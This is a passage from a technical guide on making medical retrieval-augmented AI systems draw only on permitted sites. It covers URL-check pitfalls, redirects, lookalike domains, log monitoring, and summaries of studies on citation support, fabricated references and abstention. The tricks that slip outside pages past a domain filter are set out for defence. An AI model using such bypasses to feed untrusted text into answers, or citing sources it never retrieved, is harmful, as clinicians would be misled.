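These mistakes can happen without an attacker. Websites often add text like `?ref=radiopaedia.org` to a link to record where a visitor came from. The last address leads to the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, so a loose test could give the model a 2019 version of an article that Radiopaedia has since corrected. Such addresses are also more likely to turn up when the `site:` operator fails, because a search engine that treats "radiopaedia.org" as ordinary text may rank pages with that text in their address higher.

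Programs can also parse an unusual address differently. Browsers treat a backslash as a slash, so they read `https://example.com\@radiopaedia.org` as a page on `example.com`, while some URL libraries read the hostname as `radiopaedia.org`. If the check uses such a library and the program that fetches pages parses addresses as a browser does, an outside page gets through. The simplest solution is to reject any address that contains a backslash.

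Builders should turn the table's addresses into automatic tests and run them whenever the code changes. The tests take a few minutes to write and would catch an error introduced by simplifying step 4.

### Redirects

A redirect is a server's instruction to load a different address. Websites use redirects when they rename or move a page, and most programs follow them automatically. A result with a permitted address can therefore lead to text from another site.

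Some websites have a page that only forwards visitors to a destination given in the link, as in `https://example.org/out?url=https://example.com/offer`. If `example.org` is on the permitted list, this address passes steps 1 to 4, and only checking the destination shows that the text is from `example.com`.

Checking each address before following it prevents the software from contacting the other site, whereas testing only the final address would just keep that text away from the model. The software should also limit the number of redirects, perhaps to five, because two badly configured pages can send a program back and forth indefinitely.

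Redirects can also lead from an outside address to a permitted site. Radiopaedia's suggested citations use links at `doi.org`, a service that forwards readers to a publication's current address. A strict check rejects these links even though they lead to Radiopaedia. A builder can allow `doi.org` as an intermediate address but never as the final one.

Some pages redirect with a script that runs after they load. A program that only downloads the page's text won't follow such a redirect, but one that controls a real browser will, so it has to read the address again after the page has finished loading.

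### What a correct check still lets through

The domain check only tests which site a page is on, so anything on a permitted site will pass, including text that the site's editors have never seen. On Radiopaedia this could be a case or an edit awaiting review, and other sites have comment sections and forums. A builder can also require the path to begin with `/articles/`. Without the final slash, a section called `/articles-archive/` would pass too. Even with the path requirement, the check can't distinguish reviewed from unreviewed text in the same article.

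An organisation may let another company run a subdomain such as `shop.example.org` or `events.example.org`, and step 4 accepts both. If all the useful content is on one hostname, permitting only that hostname is safer.

#### Lookalike characters

The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so someone can register a domain that readers can't tell from the real one. spinchange's *anthropic server tools*, a set of unofficial notes, mentions this as a risk for domain filters. Step 4 still detects the difference, because a computer stores the two letters as different codes and the domains don't match.

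The weak point is the permitted list. If a builder copies a domain with lookalike letters from an email into the list, the check will accept the fake site and reject the real one. The lookalike part of such a domain begins with `xn--` in the form computers use to look it up. A list of English-language sites should rarely need an entry with that prefix, so the software can flag any it finds for a person to confirm. A person also needs to check for ordinary misspellings, such as `radiopedia.org`, which looks like an American spelling, because they contain only normal letters.

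#### Copied pages

The check accepts any page with a permitted address, even if the text came from somewhere else, such as a drug company's press release on a hospital website. It also rejects an exact copy of a Radiopaedia article on a site that isn't permitted. Rejecting the copy is usually the less serious error, since the copy may be out of date and the original should be available.

#### Search-engine snippets

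A snippet is the short text a search engine shows with a result. Haystack's retriever has a mode that gives the model only snippets, without loading the pages. Chen and colleagues' system works from the five top-ranked snippets.

Snippets are quick, but their text comes from the search engine, and the permitted site may have changed the page since the engine last read it. A snippet can also stop just before an important exception. For example, it may include a dose recommendation but omit the next sentence, which says that the recommendation doesn't apply to patients with kidney disease. A system that uses only snippets also skips step 5, so it doesn't check whether the address still leads to the same page. Builders can use snippets to choose pages, then fetch those pages and give the model passages from them.

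### Signs that the restriction has stopped working

The log should include successful searches as well as rejections. For each search, it needs the number of results, the number accepted and any error message. Some patterns suggest particular faults:

| What the log shows | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Most results suddenly fail the domain check | The search engine no longer applies the site operator, or SearXNG has started using an engine that doesn't support it |
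| Many more searches return nothing, with few rejections | The search engine is blocking or limiting requests, or the site has disappeared from its index |
| Many redirects fail, all with the same destination | The site has moved to a new domain or now requires a login |
| Searches work but pages never load | An entry with a path is in a filter that compares only domains |
| Answers appear without any searches | The model is answering from its training |
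| No rejections for months | The operator works well, or the domain check isn't running |

The last pattern is ambiguous. To resolve this, the software can run an outside address such as `https://notradiopaedia.org/` through the check once a day and raise an alarm if the address passes.

A rise in empty results may come from failed searches rather than a lack of coverage. Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list when it finds no matches and an error code when the search fails, but both arrive in a response with the status 200, which normally means success. Software that checks only the status, or counts any response without results as "nothing found", would treat a failed search as a gap in the source. If a technical fault made every search in RaR fail, its reports could repeatedly state that there was not enough evidence, and readers would blame Radiopaedia. A system should retry failed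 searches and report them differently from empty ones.

Alarms should be based on the number of searches with at least one rejected result. Counting every rejected result could trigger an alarm too easily, because a single badly worded query can produce ten rejections at once. If 1% of searches normally have a rejected result, a day with 500 searches would have about 5 of them. Random variation would rarely take that number above 12, so 20 would be a good reason to look at the log.

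The log can contain sensitive information, since a query such as "liver mass six-year-old boy" may identify a patient in a small hospital. Builders can keep the counts for a long time but delete the queries after a few weeks. They should keep the rejected addresses a little longer than the queries, so that if the same specialist society appears among them every week, a clinician can consider whether it belongs on the permitted list.

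## Checking that the retrieved pages support the answer

The domain check accepts every article on a permitted site, including articles about the wrong disease. Software or a person has to check the text to find out whether a page helps answer the question. Some of this checking can happen before the model writes its answer, and some only afterwards.

### Five checks, in order

Take the question of whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. The checks would go like this:

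1. The passage is about the same condition and the same use of the treatment. An article on curing a current infection fails, because the question is about prevention.
2. It is about the same kind of patient. A trial in adult women fails, or counts at most as indirect evidence.
3. It is current, and nobody has retracted it or a study it relies on. Cochrane's 2011 review fails because the 2019 update replaced it.
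4. It gives direct evidence for or against the claim. "Repeat infections are common in children" is on topic, but it doesn't help anyone decide about antibiotics.
5. Once the model has written its answer, each citation supports the whole sentence it follows. If the sentence mentions both a small benefit and growing resistance, the cited text has to cover both.

Doing the checks in this order saves work, since a passage about the wrong disease can be rejected without checking its date. Ordinary code can do most of check 3, but the other checks need judgement from a language model or a clinician.

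Searches often return passages that are related to a claim but don't support it. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples from searches of medical literature. One search for a claim about temporarily reducing a dose of Prozac returned a passage about raising the dose of antidepressants in general. Another, for a claim about epidurals slowing labour, returned a passage containing an unanswered question about pain relief in labour. Some passages were only a table heading or a single bibliographic reference, left over from splitting a longer text.

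### Dates and retractions

To check whether a passage is current, the software has to store the source page's date, version and identifier with it. The software can then look for a newer version of the document and discard the older one. An age limit works less well. In 2020, a ten-year limit would have accepted Cochrane's 2011 review and could have rejected an older description of anatomy that was still correct. Showing the reader a passage's age is better than rejecting the passage because of it.

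Looking up each paper in a retraction database misses reviews that relied on retracted studies. To catch those, the software can also look up the studies in a review's reference list, if it can read the list. A review that cites a retracted study may still reach the right conclusion, so a person has to decide whether the study affected it.

It is hard to say how much these checks improve answers. Huang and colleagues wanted to score passages on how current they were but couldn't, because their collection, which many researchers use, doesn't include a publication date for each passage.

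### How much of what a search returns is relevant

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine a RAG system stage by stage. The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the search program MedCPT retrieved 16 passages from PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without the passages, producing 800 answers. The experts made 80,502 separate judgements.

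To count as relevant, a passage had to at least partly support one of the statements that a correct answer had to contain, so being on topic was not enough. Only 22% of the passages were relevant (28% for the patients' questions and 15% for the exam questions), and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages were.

In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) found that an even lower share of the top five passages, 15%, was relevant to the questions. The questions came from the part of a public question set that covers diabetes and digestive and kidney diseases.

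Such percentages can make a search look worse than it is. If a collection holds only one relevant passage for a question, a perfect search that returns five passages will still score 20%. Kim and colleagues' coverage figure is more worrying, because all 16 passages together supported only 33% of the statements that the answers needed.

#### How the models used the passages

GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and only 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. Llama cited 28% of the relevant passages, and its share of irrelevant citations was similar to GPT-4o's.

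Llama also cited sources that the search didn't return, which made up 38% of its references. The experts couldn't confirm the existence of 77% of these sources. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10% and 13%. Developers can prevent this with a few lines of code that reject any citation to a page the system didn't retrieve.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual error fell by 6 points from 68% for GPT-4o, and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. The share of required statements that Llama left out also rose by about 5 points. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error, but the same expert judged all four answers to a question, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages.

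Some errors came directly from the retrieved passages. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character and a film of the same name, and Llama described the character. Those passages probably came from Wikipedia, the only general source in the collection, so using only medical sources would have prevented this error. Huang and colleagues left Wikipedia out of their collection to avoid a similar problem, medical-sounding snippets from television dramas.

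Restricting the search to trusted websites would not have prevented some other errors, because the passages behind them could have come from excellent journals. Asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used that dose for other purposes. Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season instead of the length of the illness.

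Both models are old now. Their age matters more to the results on how well they selected passages than to the finding that few of the passages were relevant, because neither model did the searching.

Other studies differ on whether retrieval helps. The four open models that Fensore and colleagues tested did better without it, although the versions with retrieval were competitive on agreement with scientific consensus and on reducing harm. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, health professionals rated answers to 100 eye-care questions. With retrieval, the average score for accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23, while the score for attributing evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48. In *RAG-X* (2026), three small models were more accurate with retrieval in nearly every test.

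### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One was passage filtering, in which a model reads each passage alongside the question and discards the irrelevant ones before the answering model sees them. Without special training, GPT-4o did this badly. About 70% of the passages it kept were relevant, but it discarded two-thirds of the relevant ones. After Llama was trained on the experts' labels, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, a large improvement on 22%, but it kept only 66% of the relevant passages. A system with a filter also needs a rule for questions where the filter discards every passage.

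In query rewriting, the model first answers from memory, and the system uses that answer as its search query. This helps because an exam question full of symptoms and test results makes a poor query, while a draft answer usually contains the name of a disease. On one set of exam questions, query rewriting raised the share of passages that the trained filter accepted from 13% to 32%. However, a draft with the wrong diagnosis can retrieve good passages about the wrong disease. RaR reduces this risk by searching separately for every possible diagnosis.

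Kim and colleagues report that the combination raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over no retrieval, but their detailed results show that much of this came from retrieval alone:

| Exam question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (16 passages) | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MedMCQA (32 passages) | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA (32 passages) | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

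The 12-point gain was on MedMCQA, where plain retrieval accounts for about 9 of the points. On MedQA, the gain came entirely from the two remedies, since plain retrieval didn't help. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, so they somewhat overstate the gains. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on three datasets where it already scored well.

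### Checking claims against a collection and against Google

Another approach is to let the model write its answer and then check every claim in it. Huang and colleagues tested this on MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions about mental health and pregnancy, each with a long answer from a language model. Clinicians had marked the factual errors in these answers. Five clinicians then rechecked the 225 sentences with marked errors and agreed that 86 contained one. They rejected the other 139, which shows how hard this judgement is, even for clinicians.

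The automatic checker splits each sentence into claims and retrieves ten passages for each claim. A language model then classifies the passages as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting with one another or containing no evidence on it. If the passages refute any claim, the checker reports an error in the sentence.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the best of four search programs, these are the results for the 86 faulty sentences:

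| Where the evidence came from | Errors found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection (PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks) | 22 | 25.6% | 17.5% to 35.7% |
| Google | 15 | 17.4% | 10.9% to 26.8% |
| Google Scholar | 13 | 15.1% | 9.1% to 24.2% |
| Google and Google Scholar together | 13 | 15.1% | 9.1% to 24.2% |

Even with the fixed collection, recall, the share of real errors that the checker found, was only about one-quarter. A test across all four sources found a difference (p = 0.036), but no single pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the fixed collection did significantly better than live web search. The gap between the fixed collection and Google is seven sentences.

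Huang and colleagues describe the Google search as a way to see whether filtering for authoritative domains, such as `.edu`, `.gov` and `.org`, brings in reliable and current evidence. But the results in their printed example include Wikipedia and a `.com` site alongside Mayo Clinic and Harvard, so their comparison of Google with a fixed collection should not be treated as a test of a permitted list. In the same example, Google supplied short snippets while the fixed collection supplied whole paragraphs. Some of Google's disadvantage may therefore come from having less text.

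#### A loose sentence on a hospital's website

The same example shows how a respectable site can mislead a checker. A model had written that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". A clinician marked this as an error because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. The fixed collection defined it as a sustained drop in blood pressure of at least 20 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic within three minutes of standing. GPT-5.4 read this definition and correctly rejected the claim.

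Google returned a page from UCLA Health, a university hospital system, with the words "Feeling dizzy when standing up (orthostatic hypotension)". This wording contains the same mistake as the claim, since it equates the condition with dizziness. Other results, including one from Cleveland Clinic, correctly defined the condition as a drop in blood pressure, but GPT-5.4 accepted the claim and quoted UCLA Health in support. The UCLA page is a news article for patients, for whom the simplification is probably harmless, but it is too imprecise for checking a diagnosis. Builders who permit a hospital's site may therefore want to exclude its news section.

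#### How many passages were good enough

Huang and colleagues also scored 200 passages from each search program on five requirements. Qwen3, a general-purpose program, did best. MedCPT, which Kim and colleagues used and whose developers trained it on medical searches, did worst:

| Requirement | Qwen3 | MedCPT |
|---|---|---|
| Directly about the same thing as the claim | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Exactly the right patients and circumstances | 27.0% | 7.5% |
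| Reliable evidence | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Directly confirms or contradicts the claim | 42.0% | 18.5% |
| Intact passage | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| All five | 14.5% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the scores, which closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 50 passages. Matching the patients and circumstances was the hardest of the five requirements for both programs. The whole collection came from curated sources (PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks), yet almost half of Qwen3's passages were weak evidence, such as small studies, case reports or opinion.

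#### Why the checker misses most errors

To refute an error, the checker needs a passage that contradicts it, but medical authors state what is true and rarely deny every mistake a chatbot might make. With Qwen3's passages, GPT-5.4 judged 78% of claims supported and only 7% refuted.

The checker could instead treat every claim without clear support as an error. This raises recall on the 86 sentences from 25.6% to 55.8% but causes many more false alarms. Clinicians had marked errors in only about 2% of sentences in the full MedExpert set, and the published scores imply that roughly 3 in every 100 warnings there would be right. The original clinicians' labels were unreliable, but a doctor who got that many false alarms would soon stop reading the warnings.

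A strict relevance check can also reject the passage that would reveal an error in the answer. One answer stated that a scan makes sure the placenta is not too low, "a condition known as placenta accreta". A low placenta is placenta praevia, whereas in accreta the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. The search found a passage on placenta praevia, but the scoring counted it as only a partial match because the claim named a different condition. Builders can reduce this problem by comparing passages with both the user's question and the wording of the answer.

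Checking other claims requires a calculation or a chain of reasoning. To check that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, a model might have to convert a dose given per kilogram of body weight in the source. To check that older patients need a lower dose of a drug, it might have to combine one passage on age and liver function with another on liver function and dosing.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high used about eight times as many reasoning tokens, but recall stayed at 25.6%. Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, found more errors (34.9%), but its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases, against 89% for GPT-5.4, so some of its detections were guesses.

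The same method works much better on simpler material. On SciFact-Open, a set of claims from research abstracts, recall was 78.7%, and the fixed collection contained 81% of the papers with the evidence. An automatic checker is therefore worth running, but an answer that passes may still contain subtle errors that a clinician would notice.

### What a matching quotation proves

Zhang and colleagues used a narrower check, in which code looks for the model's quotations in the source. Fourteen models answered 222 questions written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and they had to name the guideline section for each quotation. The code searched that section, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and reference numbers. It allowed an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appeared in the right order.

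A match proves that the quoted words are in the section, which rules out invented quotations. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But the quotation may support only part of the claim, or the next sentence of the guideline may contain an exception. The ellipsis rule also lets through quotations that reverse the guideline's meaning. If a guideline said "Low-dose aspirin should not be used routinely in adults over 70", a quotation that replaced "not" with an ellipsis would pass. Most of the models rarely used ellipses, so builders would lose little by forbidding them.

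Zhang and colleagues then used another language model to judge whether the quotations supported every point of a claim. It agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70. These are the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims:

| Model | Has a matching quotation | Quotations support every point | Supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
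| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims outside the 37.1% had partial support, so they weren't necessarily false. Usually the model had added a detail that the quotation didn't include. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A clinician would still have to look up the timing, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

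The evidence was often available. When a language model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found full support for most of the incomplete claims (last column). A system could run this search automatically and add the missing quotation. Telling the models to support every point of a sentence also helped most of them, but didn't fully solve the problem. Shorter sentences might help too, since long ones were less often fully supported.

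Less often, but more dangerously, a model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or applied advice for patients with diabetes to everyone. The quotation matches the source in such cases, so a hurried reader could easily overlook how the answer differs from it.

### Citations that support the wrong answer

Many systems cite whole documents instead of quoting them. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measures the recall and precision of such citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited documents together fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement.

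Their results show that better citations don't guarantee more accurate answers. A small Llama model answered yes-or-no biomedical questions, and the system then searched PubMed for documents to cite for each sentence. When the model answered from memory, it was right 71% of the time, and citation recall was 59%. When it read retrieved documents first, it was right 83% of the time, but citation recall fell to 49%. Searching for documents that support a finished sentence can turn some up even if the sentence is irrelevant to the question or the model made it up.

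MedCite combines both approaches. The model cites documents while it writes, and the system then searches again for each sentence and adds what it finds. With GPT-4o on the same kind of questions, citation recall was 85%, up from 54% when the model cited only what it had read first. Precision rose from 57% to 84%, and the accuracy of the answers didn't change. In a restricted system, the second search needs the same site restriction and domain check as the first. Readers should also know that some citations refer to documents the model had not seen when it wrote the answer.

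For this second search, citation precision was higher with a keyword search (80%) than with a search by meaning (67%). Given a sentence about chlorotoxin, for example, a search by meaning returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin.

Builders who want a model to judge citations should test it first. Wang and colleagues compared eight models with medical doctors and found that two small models built for medical text agreed with the doctors only slightly better than chance. Two larger general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, performed best, ahead of GPT-4o.

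### Is retrieval the real limit?

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) focuses on omissions, the information an answer leaves out. A clinician can catch a hallucination, which the paper defines as a claim that nothing in the source supports, by following the link to the source. An omission has no link, so the only sure way to find one is to read everything the system searched. Roberts and colleagues also expect omissions to persist, because basic search methods have improved much more slowly than language models. In interviews, all eight clinicians raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

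The argument is about patient records, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no large study of the harm such omissions do. Studies of medical literature offer a partial test. When Wang and colleagues gave the small Llama model the ideal documents instead of the ones its search found, accuracy rose from 83% to 94%. This removed about two-thirds of the errors, which suggests retrieval was the model's main limit. But GPT-4o scored over 92% with ordinary retrieval, so a stronger model made up for most of what the search missed.

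Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that better retrieval would have helped but left many omissions. GPT-4o included 62% of the required statements for which the search had found no support, presumably from memory, and only 72% of those for which the search had found support and the model had cited it. Even the strongest model in Zeng and colleagues' test sometimes failed to incorporate a guideline revision fully, although the evidence was in its input.

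Retrieval is therefore one of several limits, and how much it matters depends on the model. Roberts and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that omissions are hard to notice. Checks on claims, quotations and citations all start from something the model wrote, so they can't find a warning it left out.

The problem should be easier to manage on a reference website than in a patient's record. An allergy may appear in a single note from years ago, while a website usually has one main article on a condition, which a clinician can read in a few minutes. The system can give the model that whole article instead of three passages from it. It can also run an extra search for exceptions, with words such as "pregnancy", "kidney disease" or "contraindications". To measure what is still missing, clinicians can take a sample of questions, list the statements that a complete answer to each one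 needs, as in Kim and colleagues' study, and count how many the system leaves out.

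## Handling questions the permitted source does not answer

One of RadioRAG's test questions concerns a 15-year-old boy with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. He has frequent nosebleeds, and X-rays of his spine also show a nodule in his right lung. The reference answer is a pulmonary varix, a widened vein in the lung. The search returned text about the causes of scoliosis, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show what three models made of it:

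| Model | With RadioRAG | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Abstained, because the text didn't give enough information | Hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia (HHT) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Scoliosis of unknown cause, with an incidental lung nodule | Neurofibromatosis type 1 |
| Llama3-70B | Neurofibromatosis type 1 | HHT |

HHT is an inherited blood vessel disorder that causes nosebleeds, and neurofibromatosis type 1 is a genetic disorder that causes tumours along nerves. All three models had the same instruction to report when they had no answer, but only GPT-4 followed it.

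No model matched the reference answer without retrieval either, so removing the restriction would not have been enough to get the case right. A wider search would have helped only if it had found a more useful text than the one on scoliosis.

The RaR study's results on the same question suggest that the reference answer may also be wrong. If HHT was the better answer, RadioRAG's passages kept GPT-4 from giving it and led Llama3-70B to replace it with a worse one.

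### Why a search comes back empty or off-topic

Radiopaedia had an article on the reference diagnosis, pulmonary venous varix, but RadioRAG's search missed it. RadioRAG searches for phrases taken from the question, and the question doesn't contain the word "varix". According to Radiopaedia's *Revisions of 'Pulmonary venous varix'*, a contributor created the article in December 2013, and an editor revised it on March 26, 2024, days before the RadioRAG tests began.

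Finding the article might not have been enough. Weerakkody, Bell and Elfeky write in *Pulmonary venous varix* that a varix can look like a mass on a chest X-ray, which fits the nodule but doesn't explain the nosebleeds. One of their references is a report on widened lung veins in HHT. A model might therefore have needed one page to link the nosebleeds to HHT and another to link HHT to the vein.

There are three main causes of a poor result, and each needs a different remedy:

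| Cause | What a clinician finds on the site | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The source lacks the answer | No page that answers the question, even when browsing | Another source, or abstention |
| The search missed the answer | One page that answers it | A better query or better ranking |
| The answer needs several pages | Parts of the answer on different pages | A separate search for each part, with all the pages given to the model together |

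The most common cause of wrong answers depends on the system. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a chatbot answered patients' questions before a medical procedure from a document of frequently asked questions. Physicians found hallucinations in 5 of its 52 answers, and for 4 of those 5 the document had no information on the question. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested systems on German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels, and their wrong answers came mainly from the search failing to find the relevant text. Relevant text is harder to find in a long guideline than in a short document, though the short document leaves more out.

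#### Telling the causes apart

This is easiest in testing, when the builders know the correct answers. For each failed question, they can rule out technical errors and then have a clinician search the site for the correct answer by name. For the boy with scoliosis, searching for "pulmonary varix" would have found the article in seconds. If the clinician finds only fragments on separate pages, the builders can give all of those pages to the model. If the model still fails, changing the search will not fix the problem.

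*RAG-X* automates part of this work. It calculates a no-hit rate, the share of questions for which none of the retrieved passages contains the reference answer. It also checks whether the model's answer stuck to the passages. In one experiment, 33.9% of responses were "lucky guesses", correct answers for which the search had not found the evidence. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have counted these as retrieval successes. The no-hit rate can't show whether the source lacks an answer or the search missed it, so a clinician still has to check.

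A live system has no correct answer to compare against, but it can check whether the passages are enough to produce one. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the context sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its instructions, matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 general-knowledge test items. A plausible answer can still be false, so an outdated guideline can count as sufficient under this definition.

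The log should also record what triggered each abstention. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates two causes of an "insufficient evidence" verdict, one where the model abstains and one where a validation rule overrides the model. In a clinical system, an override could mean that a faulty citation check is rejecting good answers, which rewriting queries won't fix.

### Guideline retrieval for HIV questions

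In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) tested two models, Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, on questions that guidelines often don't answer. They wrote or adapted 63 open-ended questions, including 11 on basic knowledge, 10 short exam questions, 21 complex patient cases, and the same 21 cases with misleading details added. The models answered with and without excerpts from American, European and WHO guidelines. If the excerpts were not sufficient, the models had to "say so and answer using best medical judgment". GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5.

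With the excerpts, both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge fell slightly. The models often responded that the excerpts lacked the information, then sometimes answered from general knowledge, as instructed, and sometimes declined to answer. One question was about which cells HIV mainly infects, a textbook fact that there is little reason to include in a treatment guideline. In one answer, the model described the excerpts instead of naming the cells.

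Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then removed the questions to which the models had responded that the guidelines lacked the answer. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama's scores for short exam questions and complex cases but lowered them for basic questions. It improved MedGemma's scores for short exam questions but lowered them for basic questions and complex cases. Retrieval didn't change either model's scores for potential harm.

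Results on the full set of questions show whether adding this guideline search helps the people who ask them. The reduced set leaves out questions where the model reported a gap, which clinicians can't predict when they ask. It can show whether the search helps on the remaining questions, but it excludes many of the failures that a restricted source causes, so it barely measures the effect of poor coverage.

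Sorting the questions by the models' own statements is also imperfect. A model may fail to report that the excerpts lack the answer, which keeps the question in the set, or it may miss a useful excerpt, which removes a question on which the search had worked. The sets are small as well, and the only category in which both models improved, short exam questions, had just 10 questions before any were removed.

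The second result is still useful for system design. If software could detect insufficient excerpts and have the model answer those questions without them, it might keep Llama's gains on harder questions and avoid some of the losses. Basic questions would need different handling, because the excerpts made those answers worse even when neither model had flagged the excerpts as insufficient.

### Six ways to respond

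#### Abstain

When a model abstains, the clinician is not given an unsupported answer and knows to look elsewhere. However, some of the withheld answers would have been right. In Joren and colleagues' tests on general questions, leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% correctly when the context was insufficient. RaR's models also gave many correct answers despite irrelevant reports.

Models don't abstain reliably without help. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval but only 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is welcome, because retrieval supplied answers. But the models also often answered wrongly when the retrieved text was insufficient, so retrieval seems to make them too confident.

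In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions, some of which lacked key details about the patient. Adding an explicit option to abstain generally increased the models' caution far more than removing those details did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. The study examined gaps in the question, not in a source, and one of its uncertainty measures counted the options a model couldn't rule out, so adding an option could by itself raise that count. Still, the results suggest that builders should include "not answered" among the outputs the model has to choose from.

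A plain instruction can also reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions about immigration, education and software, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to name any part it didn't cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With this instruction, Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered.

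RadioRAG's prompt contained a similar instruction, but two of the three models in the scoliosis case did not follow it. Mohammadi cites a study by Setiawan in which instructions to abstain worked well for small models when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. This may explain the scoliosis case, because a text on scoliosis looks like evidence about a boy with scoliosis.

Code can handle some refusals. *EidosDoc* (2026), a system for questions about business-style documents with tables and sections, returns "Not enough information" without calling a model if the search finds nothing. When the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o refused in 94% of cases, and a strict threshold on relevance scores led to refusal in 98%. Neither figure includes mistaken refusals of answerable questions, which a strict threshold would probably make more common.

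Builders need to count those mistakes separately from abstentions. RadioRAG's accuracy score gave no credit for abstaining, so GPT-4's abstention on the boy's case scored the same as Mixtral's wrong diagnosis. A team that chose its model by that score would have no reason to prefer the one that abstained.

#### Answer from the model's own knowledge, with a label

Letting the model answer from its own knowledge is reasonable for stable background facts, such as which cells HIV infects. It is much riskier for doses and recent recommendations, because the model's knowledge may be out of date and the reader has no source to check.

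*Med-Agentic* (2026) compared a medical model that reasons without searching with a system that was built on the same underlying model and searched current guidelines. On cases that depended on specific knowledge, the first scored 47.3, the second scored 58.7, and the two combined scored 63.3. When the researchers replaced the guideline passages with unrelated ones of similar length, the search system's score fell to 49.3, so most of its gain came from what the passages contained. A model that falls back on memory when the permitted source has no answer is therefore likely to do worst on the questions for which a clinician most needs a source.

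The label also has to be accurate. For one RadioRAG question, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "Hashimoto's thyroiditis", a disease of the thyroid gland, both with and without retrieval. The most relevant sources the system listed were articles on a breast condition, abdominal pain in pregnancy and breast MRI. The answer almost certainly came from the model's training, but a reader seeing those links beside it would have thought it came from Radiopaedia. A labelled answer should be in its own paragraph, with no links to pages that don't support it.

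#### Rewrite the query

A new query is the best first response when the search may have missed the answer, because it keeps the system within the trusted source. However, searching again takes time, and the new query may be for the wrong disease.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that i-MedRAG, which asks a series of follow-up queries, outperformed ordinary retrieval on complex medical exam questions. Requesting more results from the same query is less promising, because Kim and colleagues found that it increased coverage only gradually and gave the models more irrelevant passages.

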